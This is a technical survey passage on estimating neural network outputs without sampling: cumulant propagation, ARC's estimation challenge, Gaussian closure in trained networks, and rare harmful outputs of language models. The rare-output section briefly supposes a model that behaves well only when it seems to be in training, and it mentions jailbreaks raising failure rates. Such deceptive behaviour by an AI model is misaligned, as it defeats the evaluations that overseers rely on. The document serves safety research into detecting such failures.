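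Unlike sampling error, the remaining error can't be averaged out by repeating the calculation, which gives the same answer each time. Wu and colleagues tried using the method for training, by teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They applied gradient descent to an estimate of the loss from $K=2$ propagation. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a comparable amount of arithmetic. They suggest this may be partly because sampling errors are independent from step to step and tend to cancel, while the errors of cumulant propagation can accumulate. Another possible reason is that their guarantees hold only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it trains.

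### Depth and higher orders

At small widths, raising $K$ can make the estimate worse, much as extra terms did for the quartic integral when its coupling was large. A researcher who worked on ARC's method said in an online discussion that many of the series involved are asymptotic and never converge, which starts to matter at high accuracy. The theorems avoid this problem by letting the width grow as the tolerance shrinks, so that $K$ stays bounded. It is an open problem whether any method that doesn't sample can match sampling when the width is small and fixed and the tolerance goes to zero.

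Depth causes a similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most

$$c_K\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^K,$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $c_K$ depends only on $K$. They base this on a heuristic analysis, and their measured errors grow roughly as $L^K$ in deep networks. The ratio of depth to width thus appears again as the small parameter, this time for the average over inputs of a single network.

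A small ratio isn't enough to beat sampling, because the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. We can estimate where the advantage ends by setting all the constants to 1. Covariance propagation ($K=2$) takes about as much arithmetic as $n$ samples, which would give a squared error of $1/n$. Its squared error is $(L/n)^2$, so it is more accurate only if $L$ is less than $\sqrt n$. The factorized version with $K=3$ has the same limit. With $K=4$ the limit is $n^{2/5}$, which is about 9 layers at width 256. The true constants could move these limits considerably, but the estimates show why higher orders lose their advantage at smaller depths.

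No one knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. Wu and colleagues believe there is a non-sampling algorithm whose error doesn't grow with depth.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to find better methods. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activations in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also hoped contestants would find ways to handle deeper networks, where its own methods break down.

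The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8. *Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs* (Stewart and Xie, 2026) describes the score as the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used, or by 0.1 if the fraction was smaller than that. Using less compute could therefore reduce a method's score by up to a factor of ten. The whole budget was enough for about 65,000 runs of a network.

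Even so, the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, the organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The successful entries were far from plain Monte Carlo, though, and used what their designers knew about the networks.

Stewart and Xie noticed that many neurons in the later layers are almost always off or almost always on. In one network, the first layer had no such neurons, but in the last layer 73 of the 256 neurons were off for nearly every input and 77 were on. Their program uses a Gaussian approximation, much like propagation with $K=1$, to sort the neurons into types. It then skips most of the arithmetic for the inactive ones and uses the saved computation to run more samples. A poor approximation mainly leads to bad sorting, which a few pilot samples can correct. On 50 public networks the median squared error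 was $2.3\times10^{-7}$. Neurons that were almost always on contributed most of the total error, and systematic bias accounted for less than 0.1 percent of their share.

Another successful approach replaced random inputs with a fixed, highly symmetric set. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a set of directions over which every polynomial of degree five or less has the same average as over the whole sphere. The squared error was $2.4\times10^{-7}$, compared with $6.5\times10^{-7}$ for the plain Monte Carlo reference.

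Most public information about the other entries comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's summary of dozens of write-ups. The contestant compiled it with the help of a language model and mostly repeated contestants' own measurements, so its numbers are less reliable than those in the published paper.

According to the census, an entrant called kaileh57 proved that fixed sets of directions like this can hardly be improved. For an infinitely wide random network of depth 32, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can reduce the error measure by more than about 0.023 percent compared with the complete symmetric set. The bound concerns an average over random networks, so it does not settle how much a method could gain by choosing its inputs to suit each network.

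### Why cumulant methods fell behind

The amount of computation required was one obstacle. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, even the version of $K=3$ propagation that uses fewer operations, which at this depth is the basic one, would have needed about 1.7 times the first-phase budget. A contestant estimated that exactly updating the third-order cumulants would take between 1.4 and 3.4 times the budget.

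On accuracy, the contestants Team Puffi measured how the squared error of cumulant propagation grew with depth, and jamesrahenry reports exponents of 2.69 for $K=3$ and 4.13 for $K=4$, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. The team also designed a method that needs less computation. It keeps the third-order cumulants but compresses the fourth-order information into at most four patterns of variation. On the same networks, its squared error was 77 percent lower than with $K=3$ and 48 percent lower than with $K=4$, and grew with an exponent of 2.21. This suggests that the published algorithm can be improved without adding higher orders. But the new method's error was about eight times that of the symmetric set of inputs. Its compression also relies on coefficients that the team fitted to 160 networks, so the proof for cumulant propagation doesn't cover it.

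Other contestants tested how well Gaussian closure could do with perfect inputs. One, keenanpepper, inserted the true means and covariances at every layer and estimated the next layer's means. The squared error in the last layer was $8.1\times10^{-7}$, slightly worse than spending the whole budget on plain sampling. At this depth and width, the cumulants that Gaussian closure leaves out are enough to cause significant error on their own. The idealized method would still have beaten sampling by a factor of 4.7 for the same amount of arithmetic, but it requires information that contestants didn't have.

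Fitted constants created another problem. The contestant trim_qewas tuned a method based on means and covariances until it worked well, then replaced its estimated variances with the true ones. The error became 8.5 times larger. The tuned constants had been compensating for several errors at once, so they no longer fit when one of those errors was corrected. Tuning shows only how well the whole method works on networks like those used for tuning, whereas a controlled approximation with a proven error bound gives the size of each neglected term separately.

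Depth and width both contribute to these failures. jamesrahenry compared an analytic method with the same amount of plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. Measured by median error, sampling became more accurate than the analytic method before 24 layers at width 64, at around 32 layers at width 256, and at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. These figures are consistent with a crossover depth of about $2\sqrt n$, in line with the rough estimate above for $K=2$, but the comparison is too coarse to establish such a law. The networks in the first phase were almost exactly at the crossover. The strongest entries were several times better than plain sampling, so an analytic method had to beat plain sampling by a wide margin to win.

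The public leaderboard is an incomplete guide to what is possible. A rescoring removed two leading entries whose errors were smaller than any published method could explain. The best remaining entry has a reported squared error of $3.6\times10^{-8}$, about a fifth of the error with symmetric sets of inputs. Its author had not published the method when the census appeared. The organisers were still re-evaluating first-phase entries on new networks when they announced the second phase.

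For that phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64, so if the conjecture is right, the error bound for $K=2$ falls by a factor of 64. The budget again allows about 65,000 runs. Covariance propagation would use only about 5 percent of the budget, but factorized $K=3$ propagation would need about four times the budget, so contestants who want to use third-order cumulants will have to find a way to track them with less computation.

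## Gaussian and independence assumptions in trained networks

Cumulant propagation is controlled for wide random networks because random weights make the neglected cumulants small. After training, these cumulants are no longer guaranteed to be small. People still use Gaussian approximations on trained networks, and in one published test the estimated means and variances were within 1 percent of the values obtained by sampling. But in some simple examples the error is large at any network width.

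### What training changes

According to *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022), when weights are independent and random with typical size $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, the order-$r$ cumulants of the signals entering a layer are at most of order $n^{1-r/2}$. The third-order cumulants therefore shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ and the fourth-order ones at least as fast as $1/n$.

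Training can make neurons depend on each other, and a Gaussian approximation may then fail to improve with width. Suppose $n$ ReLU neurons all learn to respond to the same standard normal signal $z$, and a neuron in the next layer receives their average. The average is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which is zero half of the time and so is not Gaussian. If the next neuron subtracts 0.5 and applies another ReLU, its mean activation is 0.198. Gaussian closure, which treats the average as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, gives 0.186. The error is 6 percent at every width, because each added neuron has the same activation as the others and leaves the average unchanged.

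Fischer and colleagues derive conditions under which Gaussian closure still works in a wide trained network. The weights must stay of order $1/\sqrt n$, and correlations between pairs of neurons must be at most of order $1/n$. The next layer's weights must also combine the activations so that different neurons receive nearly uncorrelated signals. All cumulants above the second order are then at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The weights can move far from their initial values, so the result isn't limited to the lazy regime. But training doesn't guarantee these conditions, so each network has to be checked, and the copied neurons violate the condition on correlations. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for closure to work.

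### Exact integrals and an assumed Gaussian

The method that requires the least computation propagates only the mean and variance of each neuron and treats different neurons as independent. Gast and Roth used it in 2018 to train networks that output estimates of their own uncertainty. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, show that it can greatly underestimate the variance. If $m$ hidden neurons all copy the same standard normal input and the output is their average, the true variance is 1 for every $m$, but the method gives $1/m$, or 0.01 for 100 neurons. Kuang and Lin saw the same kind of underestimate in many of their test networks, including a wide one with trained weights.

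Other methods propagate the whole covariance matrix. The previous section's series for the covariance of two activations comes from *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024). The series is exact when the incoming signals are jointly Gaussian. Wright et al. tested it on two ReLU neurons whose signals had variance 1 and correlation 0.5, over a wide range of means. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four.

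Kuang and Lin replace the series with closed formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU and GeLU, and extend them to residual layers. Wu and colleagues point out that this gains little accuracy in a wide random network, because the first term of the series is already nearly enough. Correlations can be large in a trained network, which makes the first term less accurate. For ReLU, if the two inputs have means of zero, variances of one and a correlation of 0.5, the first term gives an output covariance of 0.125, while the exact value is 0.145.

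Fischer and colleagues use a separate mean and covariance for each class of inputs. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, this means ten Gaussians, one per digit, which is a more plausible description of the images than a single Gaussian.

All these covariance formulas assume that the signals entering the next layer are Gaussian. If the network's input is Gaussian, the signals entering the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian, whatever the weights. An exact formula then gives the means and covariances of the activations, and matrix multiplication gives those of the signals entering the second hidden layer. Those signals are no longer Gaussian, but the method treats them as if they were. The output's mean and covariance are therefore exact for a network with one hidden layer and approximate for deeper ones. Wright and colleagues state the Gaussian assumption explicitly, cite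 the central limit theorem as a loose justification, and leave a theory of when it holds to future work.

Kuang and Lin give an example in which the Gaussian assumption fails at the second step. A hidden neuron outputs 2 when a standard normal input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The next neuron fires when this output exceeds 3, which never happens, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed 3 with probability 0.023. Multiplying the second neuron's output by a large enough weight can make the error in the final output arbitrarily large.

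### Small input noise as a small parameter

If we consider only inputs close to one fixed input, the size of the input noise can serve as a small parameter for trained networks. Kuang and Lin consider Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $\sigma$. They prove that, for any fixed network with a smooth enough activation function, propagating exact means and covariances gives an error of order $\sigma^4$ as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Replacing the network with its linear approximation generally gives an error of order $\sigma^2$. When $\sigma$ is small, halving it therefore divides the error by about 16 with the first method and by about 4 with the second.

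We can see where $\sigma^4$ comes from in a single neuron. If its output for a small disturbance $x$ is roughly $ax+\tfrac12bx^2$, its third cumulant is about $3a^2b\,\sigma^4$, and its fourth is of order $\sigma^6$. The method gets the mean and variance right, so the third cumulant is the largest quantity it discards.

This is a controlled approximation that doesn't need random weights or a large width. It does require the activation function to have four bounded derivatives, which allows GeLU but not ReLU. The theorem bounds the error in averages of smooth functions of the output, but not the error in the probability of crossing a sharp threshold. The constant can also grow quickly with depth. A layer that doubles distances in some direction can multiply the error bound by $2^4=16$, so ten such layers can multiply it by about $10^{12}$. Kuang and Lin did observe the predicted rate in an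 experiment on a deep sine network.

Small noise added to one image is a reasonable model of a faulty camera, but a poor model of the whole range of inputs a deployed network receives. For that range, the theorem provides no small parameter.

### Measured errors

Wright and colleagues compared their method with sampling on a network trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers with ReLU, each followed by a convolution that shrinks the image, and then two fully connected layers. They added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix to a test image, ran 75,000 noisy copies through the network, and repeated this 200 times. They also tested untrained networks with random Gaussian inputs. The table gives the ratio of the sampled value to the propagated one, so 1 means perfect agreement.

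| Network | Ratio of means | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected, 4 layers | 1.000 ± 0.014 | 1.010 ± 0.011 |
| Random, fully connected, 8 layers | 1.000 ± 0.001 | 1.016 ± 0.017 |
| Random, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.001 ± 0.021 | 1.007 ± 0.006 |
| Random, convolutional, 8 layers | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.009 ± 0.007 |
| Trained on MNIST, averages for the ten outputs | 0.999 to 1.001 | 1.001 to 1.009 |

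Variance propagation was about as accurate for the trained network as for the random ones, although the architectures differ too much for a strict comparison. With 75,000 runs, the sampling error in the variance of a nearly Gaussian output is typically about 0.5 percent, which accounts for much of the scatter between repeats. The average over 200 repeats is more precise. The propagated variance was slightly too low for all ten outputs, so there is probably a real bias, but it is below 1 percent. An older method, which approximates the network as well as the distributions, underestimated the same variances much more, with sampled values 38 to 73 percent higher than its estimates.

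These are strong results for a small network with noise around single images. They cover only the means and variances of the outputs.

Fischer and colleagues compared the whole predicted output distribution with the observed one. Their task had two-dimensional inputs in four Gaussian clusters, with diagonally opposite clusters belonging to the same class. The two distributions were further apart in the 50 trained networks than in the 50 random ones, and the gap grew mildly with depth. They consider the increase modest and the theory still usable after training.

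The MNIST experiments used networks of width 100 with one to four hidden layers and the activation function $z+\tfrac12z^2$. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of at least about 94 percent. Training on artificial images, drawn from a Gaussian for each digit, reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Training the weights using only the propagated means and covariances reduced it by a further 0.9 points. Most of the loss therefore came from treating the images as Gaussian rather than from Gaussian closure inside the network.

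But accuracy after training is an indirect test, because training can compensate for a bad approximation. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with a standard normal $Z$ and a formula that wrongly gives $aZ$ a variance of $2a$. A model trained with this formula to match a variance of $s^2$ would learn $a=s^2/2$ and seem to fit perfectly. When Wright and colleagues trained small networks with random weights on nine datasets, replacing an older covariance formula with their more accurate one changed the average test score (a log-likelihood) by at most 0.08. The table avoids this problem by comparing estimates for an already trained network with sampling.

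### Three signs

For some purposes, the mean and covariance of the output are enough. For example, a network's expected squared error depends only on the output's variance and the distance between its mean and the target. However, the probability that a neuron crosses a threshold can also depend on many other features of the distribution of its values.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $x_3=x_1x_2$. A network can produce this product with two ReLU neurons, because for signs

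$$x_1x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)-1 .$$

Every pair of the three signs is independent, so all the covariances are zero. Suppose a neuron fires when $x_1+x_2+x_3$ exceeds 2.5, which happens only when all three are positive. Since $x_3$ is positive whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ both are, the neuron fires with probability 1/4. Assuming that all three signs are independent would give 1/8. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the sum, 0 and 3, would give 0.074.

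Using the means and covariances more cleverly cannot fix this. If we set $x_3=-x_1x_2$ instead, they stay the same, but the neuron never fires. A method that uses only means and covariances must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 1/8 in one of them.

The third-order cumulant $\kappa[x_1,x_2,x_3]$ is $+1$ in the first case and $-1$ in the second. Given that the variables are signs, the probability that all three are positive is $(1+\kappa)/8$, which gives the correct answers of 1/4 and 0. However, adding the usual third-order correction to the Gaussian estimate only raises it from 0.074 to 0.104 in the first case, because the sum takes only two values and a slightly skewed bell curve is a poor fit.

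Fischer and colleagues built a classification task in which the two classes have identical means and covariances but different third-order cumulants. Ordinary networks were about 96 percent accurate. Networks trained on propagated means and covariances did no better than guessing, but including the third-order cumulants in the first layer raised their accuracy almost to that of ordinary networks.

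Variables can be dependent even when all their cumulants up to any given order match those of independent variables. For example, take $k-1$ independent random signs and let the last sign be their product. Any $k-1$ of the $k$ signs are then independent, so every cumulant below order $k$ is the same as for $k$ independent signs. About $k$ ReLU neurons can compute the product of all $k$ signs, which here is always $+1$. A method that only uses cumulants below order $k$ can't distinguish this case from independent signs, for which the average product is 0. Raising the order doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction works with a larger $k$. It also soon becomes impractical, since 256 neurons have about $10^{24}$ cumulants of order 10, counting duplicates.

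Only one of those cumulants matters for a given product of ten signs. A large cumulant of this kind would be very unlikely in a random network, but training can create one because it is useful for the task. ARC therefore expects specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian to matter much more in trained networks, and says that its algorithm would have to adapt to track them.

### Networks with a trained second layer

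*Competing with sampling*, ARC's 2025 account of its research, examines a case between random and fully trained networks. The network has one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, but the weights out of it are either trained or chosen to make estimation as difficult as possible. The output neuron applies its own activation function to the signal it receives, and the goal is to estimate its average output over standard normal inputs.

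ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here. With the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants need not be low-order, so dropping the high-order ones may discard most of the important terms.

An example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the network has a single input $x$ and tanh neurons in the hidden layer. With enough neurons, suitable second-layer weights can bring the signal entering the output neuron as close as we like to

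$$f(x)=\frac{x^3-3x}{\sqrt6}.$$

This signal has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0, like a standard normal variable, but its fourth cumulant is 90. If the output neuron is a ReLU, its true average is 0.308, and Gaussian closure gives 0.399. Including the fourth cumulant through the series from the previous section makes the estimate much worse. It subtracts about 1.50 and gives an average of $-1.10$, which is impossible because a ReLU's output can't be negative.

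ARC instead tracks the signal entering the output neuron as a polynomial in the network's inputs, written in Hermite polynomials. In the example, a single coefficient, $1/\sqrt6$, specifies the whole function because $x^3-3x$ is itself a Hermite polynomial. With $n_0$ inputs, the coefficients of degree $d$ form a table with $n_0^d$ entries, and ARC calls these tables the ש-tensors. Their size does not depend on the number of hidden neurons, so a wide enough hidden layer has more weights than the tables have entries.

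One task is to obtain the tables. ARC's estimator receives them as advice along with the weights, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them while the second layer trains. The other task is to calculate the signal's cumulants from the tables. Each cumulant is an infinite sum whose terms are products of copies of the tables, summed over shared indices. The variance is easy to calculate. In the example, it is $3!$ times the square of the coefficient, which equals 1. Higher cumulants involve many more combinations.

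If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time that sampling would take. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking in 2025 for a faster way to calculate the terms and to recognise which ones it could ignore. It acknowledged that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity. The setting is also narrow, since practical networks have more layers, all of which are trained.

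### What sampling can check

Gaussian propagation can still be a reasonable method for ordinary trained networks despite these failures. Sampling needs about 20,000 runs to estimate the variance of a nearly Gaussian output to within 1 percent. For a fully connected network of width 100, propagating the covariances takes roughly as much arithmetic as 100 runs, and sampling with only 100 runs would have a typical error of 14 percent. Gaussian propagation had average errors of 1.0 and 1.6 percent on the random networks of that width in the table.

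Sampling can also expose a serious error when the event in question is common. In the example with three signs, 100 runs would usually put the firing rate within about 0.04 of the true 0.25, far from the Gaussian estimate of 0.074. Someone could test the approximation this way on a few hundred inputs and then rely on it for similar ones, but they would be extrapolating from cases in which the method worked, with no bound on the error in the next case.

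The check becomes much harder as the event becomes rarer. Suppose there are 20 signs and the last is the product of the others. All 20 are then positive about once in 524,000 runs, twice as often as independence would predict. A million runs would produce about two such events on average, compared with about one if the signs were independent, which is too small a difference to tell reliably which description is right.

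## Estimating rare harmful outputs

A model that produces no harmful output in 10,000 test runs could still have a true rate of 3 in 10,000, because about one in 20 such tests would find no harmful outputs at that rate. A service that handles a million queries a day would then produce about 300 harmful outputs daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a rate of one in a million means one harmful output a day on average at that volume. A test of 10,000 runs would have only a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful output at that rate.

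The rate also depends on the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as a reason to care about outputs too rare to appear in training. For example, if people start sharing a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) and the inputs that cause a one-in-a-million failure become 10,000 times more common, the failure rate rises to one in a hundred. A harder case is a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. To detect this, Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under it. That chance might be tiny, so the estimate would be useful only if its relative error were small.

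### Why a good fit in the bulk fails in the tail

Most of the bounds in earlier sections limit the absolute error. If a method is accurate to within 0.01 and estimates a probability of one in a million, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. For a random network with one hidden ReLU layer of width $n$, the explicit error bound is $40/n$, which guarantees a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 percent only if the width is at least 400 million.

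One might hope to fix the tail by correcting the Gaussian. For a symmetric distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the first correction to the chance of exceeding $x$ is

$$P(X>x)\approx Q(x)+\frac{\kappa}{24}\,(x^3-3x)\,g(x),$$

where $g$ is the standard normal density and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The table uses $\kappa=0.24$, roughly the value at a fixed input for random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256. We can estimate the actual probabilities numerically, because the output is Gaussian once we fix the hidden layers, with a variance $q$ whose distribution we know.

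| Threshold in standard deviations | Gaussian probability | Change from the first correction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | −3% | −3% |
| 3 | 0.00135 | +59% | about +55% |
| 5 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | +570% | about +1,900% |

The correction works well at three standard deviations. At five, it is almost six times as large as the estimate it corrects, and the corrected estimate is still only a third of the true probability. If the excess kurtosis were −0.24 instead, the formula would give a negative probability at five standard deviations.

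For large $x$, the relative correction grows roughly like $\kappa x^4/24$. The excess kurtosis of a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ is about $15L/n$, so the correction scales roughly as $Lx^4/n$, and a small $L/n$ is not enough to make it small. A network with four hidden layers would need a width of about 14,000 to keep the first correction below 10 percent at five standard deviations.

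The extra probability comes from networks with unusually large $q$. About half of the outputs beyond five standard deviations come from the roughly 2 percent of networks in which $q$ exceeds 1.7. These networks have little effect on the bulk of the distribution, so they barely change a measure of overall fit.

### Theorems about relative error

Some limit theorems do control relative error, but only for thresholds in a stated range. Harald Cramér proved the classic example, a moderate deviation theorem, in 1938. It covers a sum of $n$ independent, symmetric terms with the same distribution, whose tails fall at least exponentially, with the sum scaled to have variance 1. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the sum's true tail probability to the Gaussian one approaches 1, even if the threshold $x$ also grows, as long as it grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$. Without symmetry, $x$ must generally grow more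 slowly than $n^{1/6}$.

It applies directly to a random network with one hidden ReLU layer, because the output is such a sum. It also extends to deeper ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, no biases and a fixed depth. Changing the output's variance from 1 to $q$ multiplies the tail probability by roughly $e^{x^2(q-1)/2}$. Since $q$ typically differs from 1 by about $\sqrt{5L/n}$, the exponent tends to 0 if $x$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$. Networks with $q$ far above 1 become exponentially rare as the width grows, so they have a negligible effect on the tail probability in this range.

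But $n^{1/4}$ is only 4 at width 256 and 10 at width 10,000. A one-in-a-million event lies 4.75 standard deviations out, so we can't assume the limit is accurate there at ordinary widths.

Large deviation theorems cover thresholds further out, proportional to $\sqrt n$, and typically control only the logarithm of the probability. For example, the large deviation estimate of the chance of at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is $e^{-20.1}$, or $1.8\times10^{-9}$. The true chance is $1.4\times10^{-10}$, so the estimate is 13 times too high even though its logarithm is within about 11 percent of the correct value.

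For a random network with one hidden ReLU layer, this kind of calculation gives a far tail that falls like $e^{-x\sqrt{n/2}}$, which is much heavier than the Gaussian $e^{-x^2/2}$ once $x$ is large enough. With $L$ hidden layers, the logarithm of the tail probability eventually falls like $-x^{2/(L+1)}$. The input passes through $L+1$ sets of weights, so each set only has to be about $x^{1/(L+1)}$ times larger to make the output $x$ times larger. The log-probability of Gaussian weights being larger by some factor falls as the square of that factor.

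At any fixed width, the ratio of the true probability to the Gaussian estimate grows without bound as $x$ increases. By a rough calculation, this far-tail regime does not begin until about 30 standard deviations out for a network with four hidden layers of width 256. Events at four or five standard deviations are too far out for the Gaussian to be reliable, but not far enough for the far-tail formula to apply.

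All these results concern the average over weights at a fixed input. For one given ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, the heavy tails disappear. The network's output changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input, for some constant $K$, so by a standard inequality the chance that the output exceeds its mean by $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/(2K^2)}$. This bound is explicit and holds for trained weights too. But the easiest bound on $K$ is the product of the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices, which is about 181 for a random network with four hidden layers and the usual initialisation. With that value, the bound on the probability falls to one in a million only for outputs about 950 above the mean, while a typical output has a size of about 1.4.

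### Conditions with a shared cause

A catastrophe may require several things to go wrong at once. ARC gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network has shown that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a $10^{-18}$ chance of a catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

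Suppose instead that one input in 100 million contains something that triggers all three conditions, and that the conditions are otherwise independent. Each condition still has a probability of about one in a million, because the shared cause adds only 1 percent to it. But the chance of a catastrophe is now about $10^{-8}$, which is 10 billion times the estimate that assumes full independence.

This dependence would be very hard to detect by sampling. The correlation between any two conditions is only 0.01, and 3 million runs would have a 3 percent chance of including the shared cause. The absolute error of the independent estimate is also only $10^{-8}$. The three separate probabilities show only that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, so any lower estimate needs an argument that the conditions are independent. ARC's example assumes that such an argument exists. Without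 one, multiplying the probabilities is an uncontrolled approximation, and each further condition can make the estimate wrong by another factor of a million.

### Searching for failures

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) with one, two or four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is independent of the others. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution and chose tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

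One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution under which the rare output is more common, then weights each occurrence by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that raise that output's score. One version adjusted each position in the text separately, and another took a random walk through whole texts. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which they attribute to interactions between tokens.

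The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without searching for inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and the other containing the remainder. They then treated the parts as independent and combined the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4 billion artificial activations, enough to include events with a probability of one in a billion.

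Importance sampling gave the best results overall, followed by the recombination method. Fitting a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate.

The ranking of methods depends on the error measure. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ as $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has infinite error. Since many estimates were zero, they first adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone checking a deployed model would not have those probabilities.

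Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that can handle estimates of zero without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no successful inputs and returned zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to the assumption of independence, since language model activations contain large outliers that can leave uncorrelated parts dependent.

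They also tested their own method, based on a technique called multilevel splitting. It expresses a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, so that one in a million might become six factors of one in ten. Each factor is estimated by sampling activations that have already passed the previous level. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method scored better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method scored better because of its upward bias. That bias could be useful to someone screening for catastrophes, but it might not be upward in another model.

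The comparison is least certain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate treated as its true probability is uncertain by about half.

The error in importance sampling shrinks as the number of samples grows, but its size also depends on how well the sampling distribution covers the inputs that cause the rare output. Even an unbiased method can be wrong almost every time. For example, a method that returns 1,000 times the true probability once in a thousand attempts, and zero otherwise, is right on average. If the search misses every failure, nothing in the samples shows that the estimate is wrong.

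The recombination method has no parameter that can be adjusted to make its error arbitrarily small, because more runs do not make the two parts independent. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so more sampling cannot remove the error from a poor fit. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but it still treats its coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to the tails of this distribution.

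Even so, Wu and Hilton see reason to keep working on methods that don't search. Searching for a program's rare outputs can be hopeless even when their probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash, but treating the function's outputs as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$. In addition, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which uses discovered failures as training examples. Lowering an estimate that doesn't depend on finding failures might reduce failures that no search has found.

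Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger language models and to whole responses. They fixed the query and estimated how often a model's random choice of words would lead to a harmful answer. To make harmful answers more common, they altered the model's internal activations, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but it covers only one query. They found that innocent rewording of the query could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

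### Rare events in wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested whether cumulant propagation, which estimates a network's average output from its weights, can also estimate the probability of rare events. They took random networks with three ReLU layers of width 256 and added a final layer of neurons that fire only when their signal exceeds 3, so each neuron's average output is the probability that it fires. Using cumulants up to the third order took about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700.

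For probabilities of about 2 in a million, the typical error of cumulant propagation was under 30 percent of the typical probability. It beat all the alternatives until the probabilities fell to around 2 in 100 million. For the very smallest probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

The alternatives included Gaussian estimates based on each signal's mean and variance. Their accuracy was about the same whether these were sampled or propagated, so most of their error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Adding a third cumulant estimated by sampling made the estimates more accurate, and propagating the cumulants through the network made them more accurate still.

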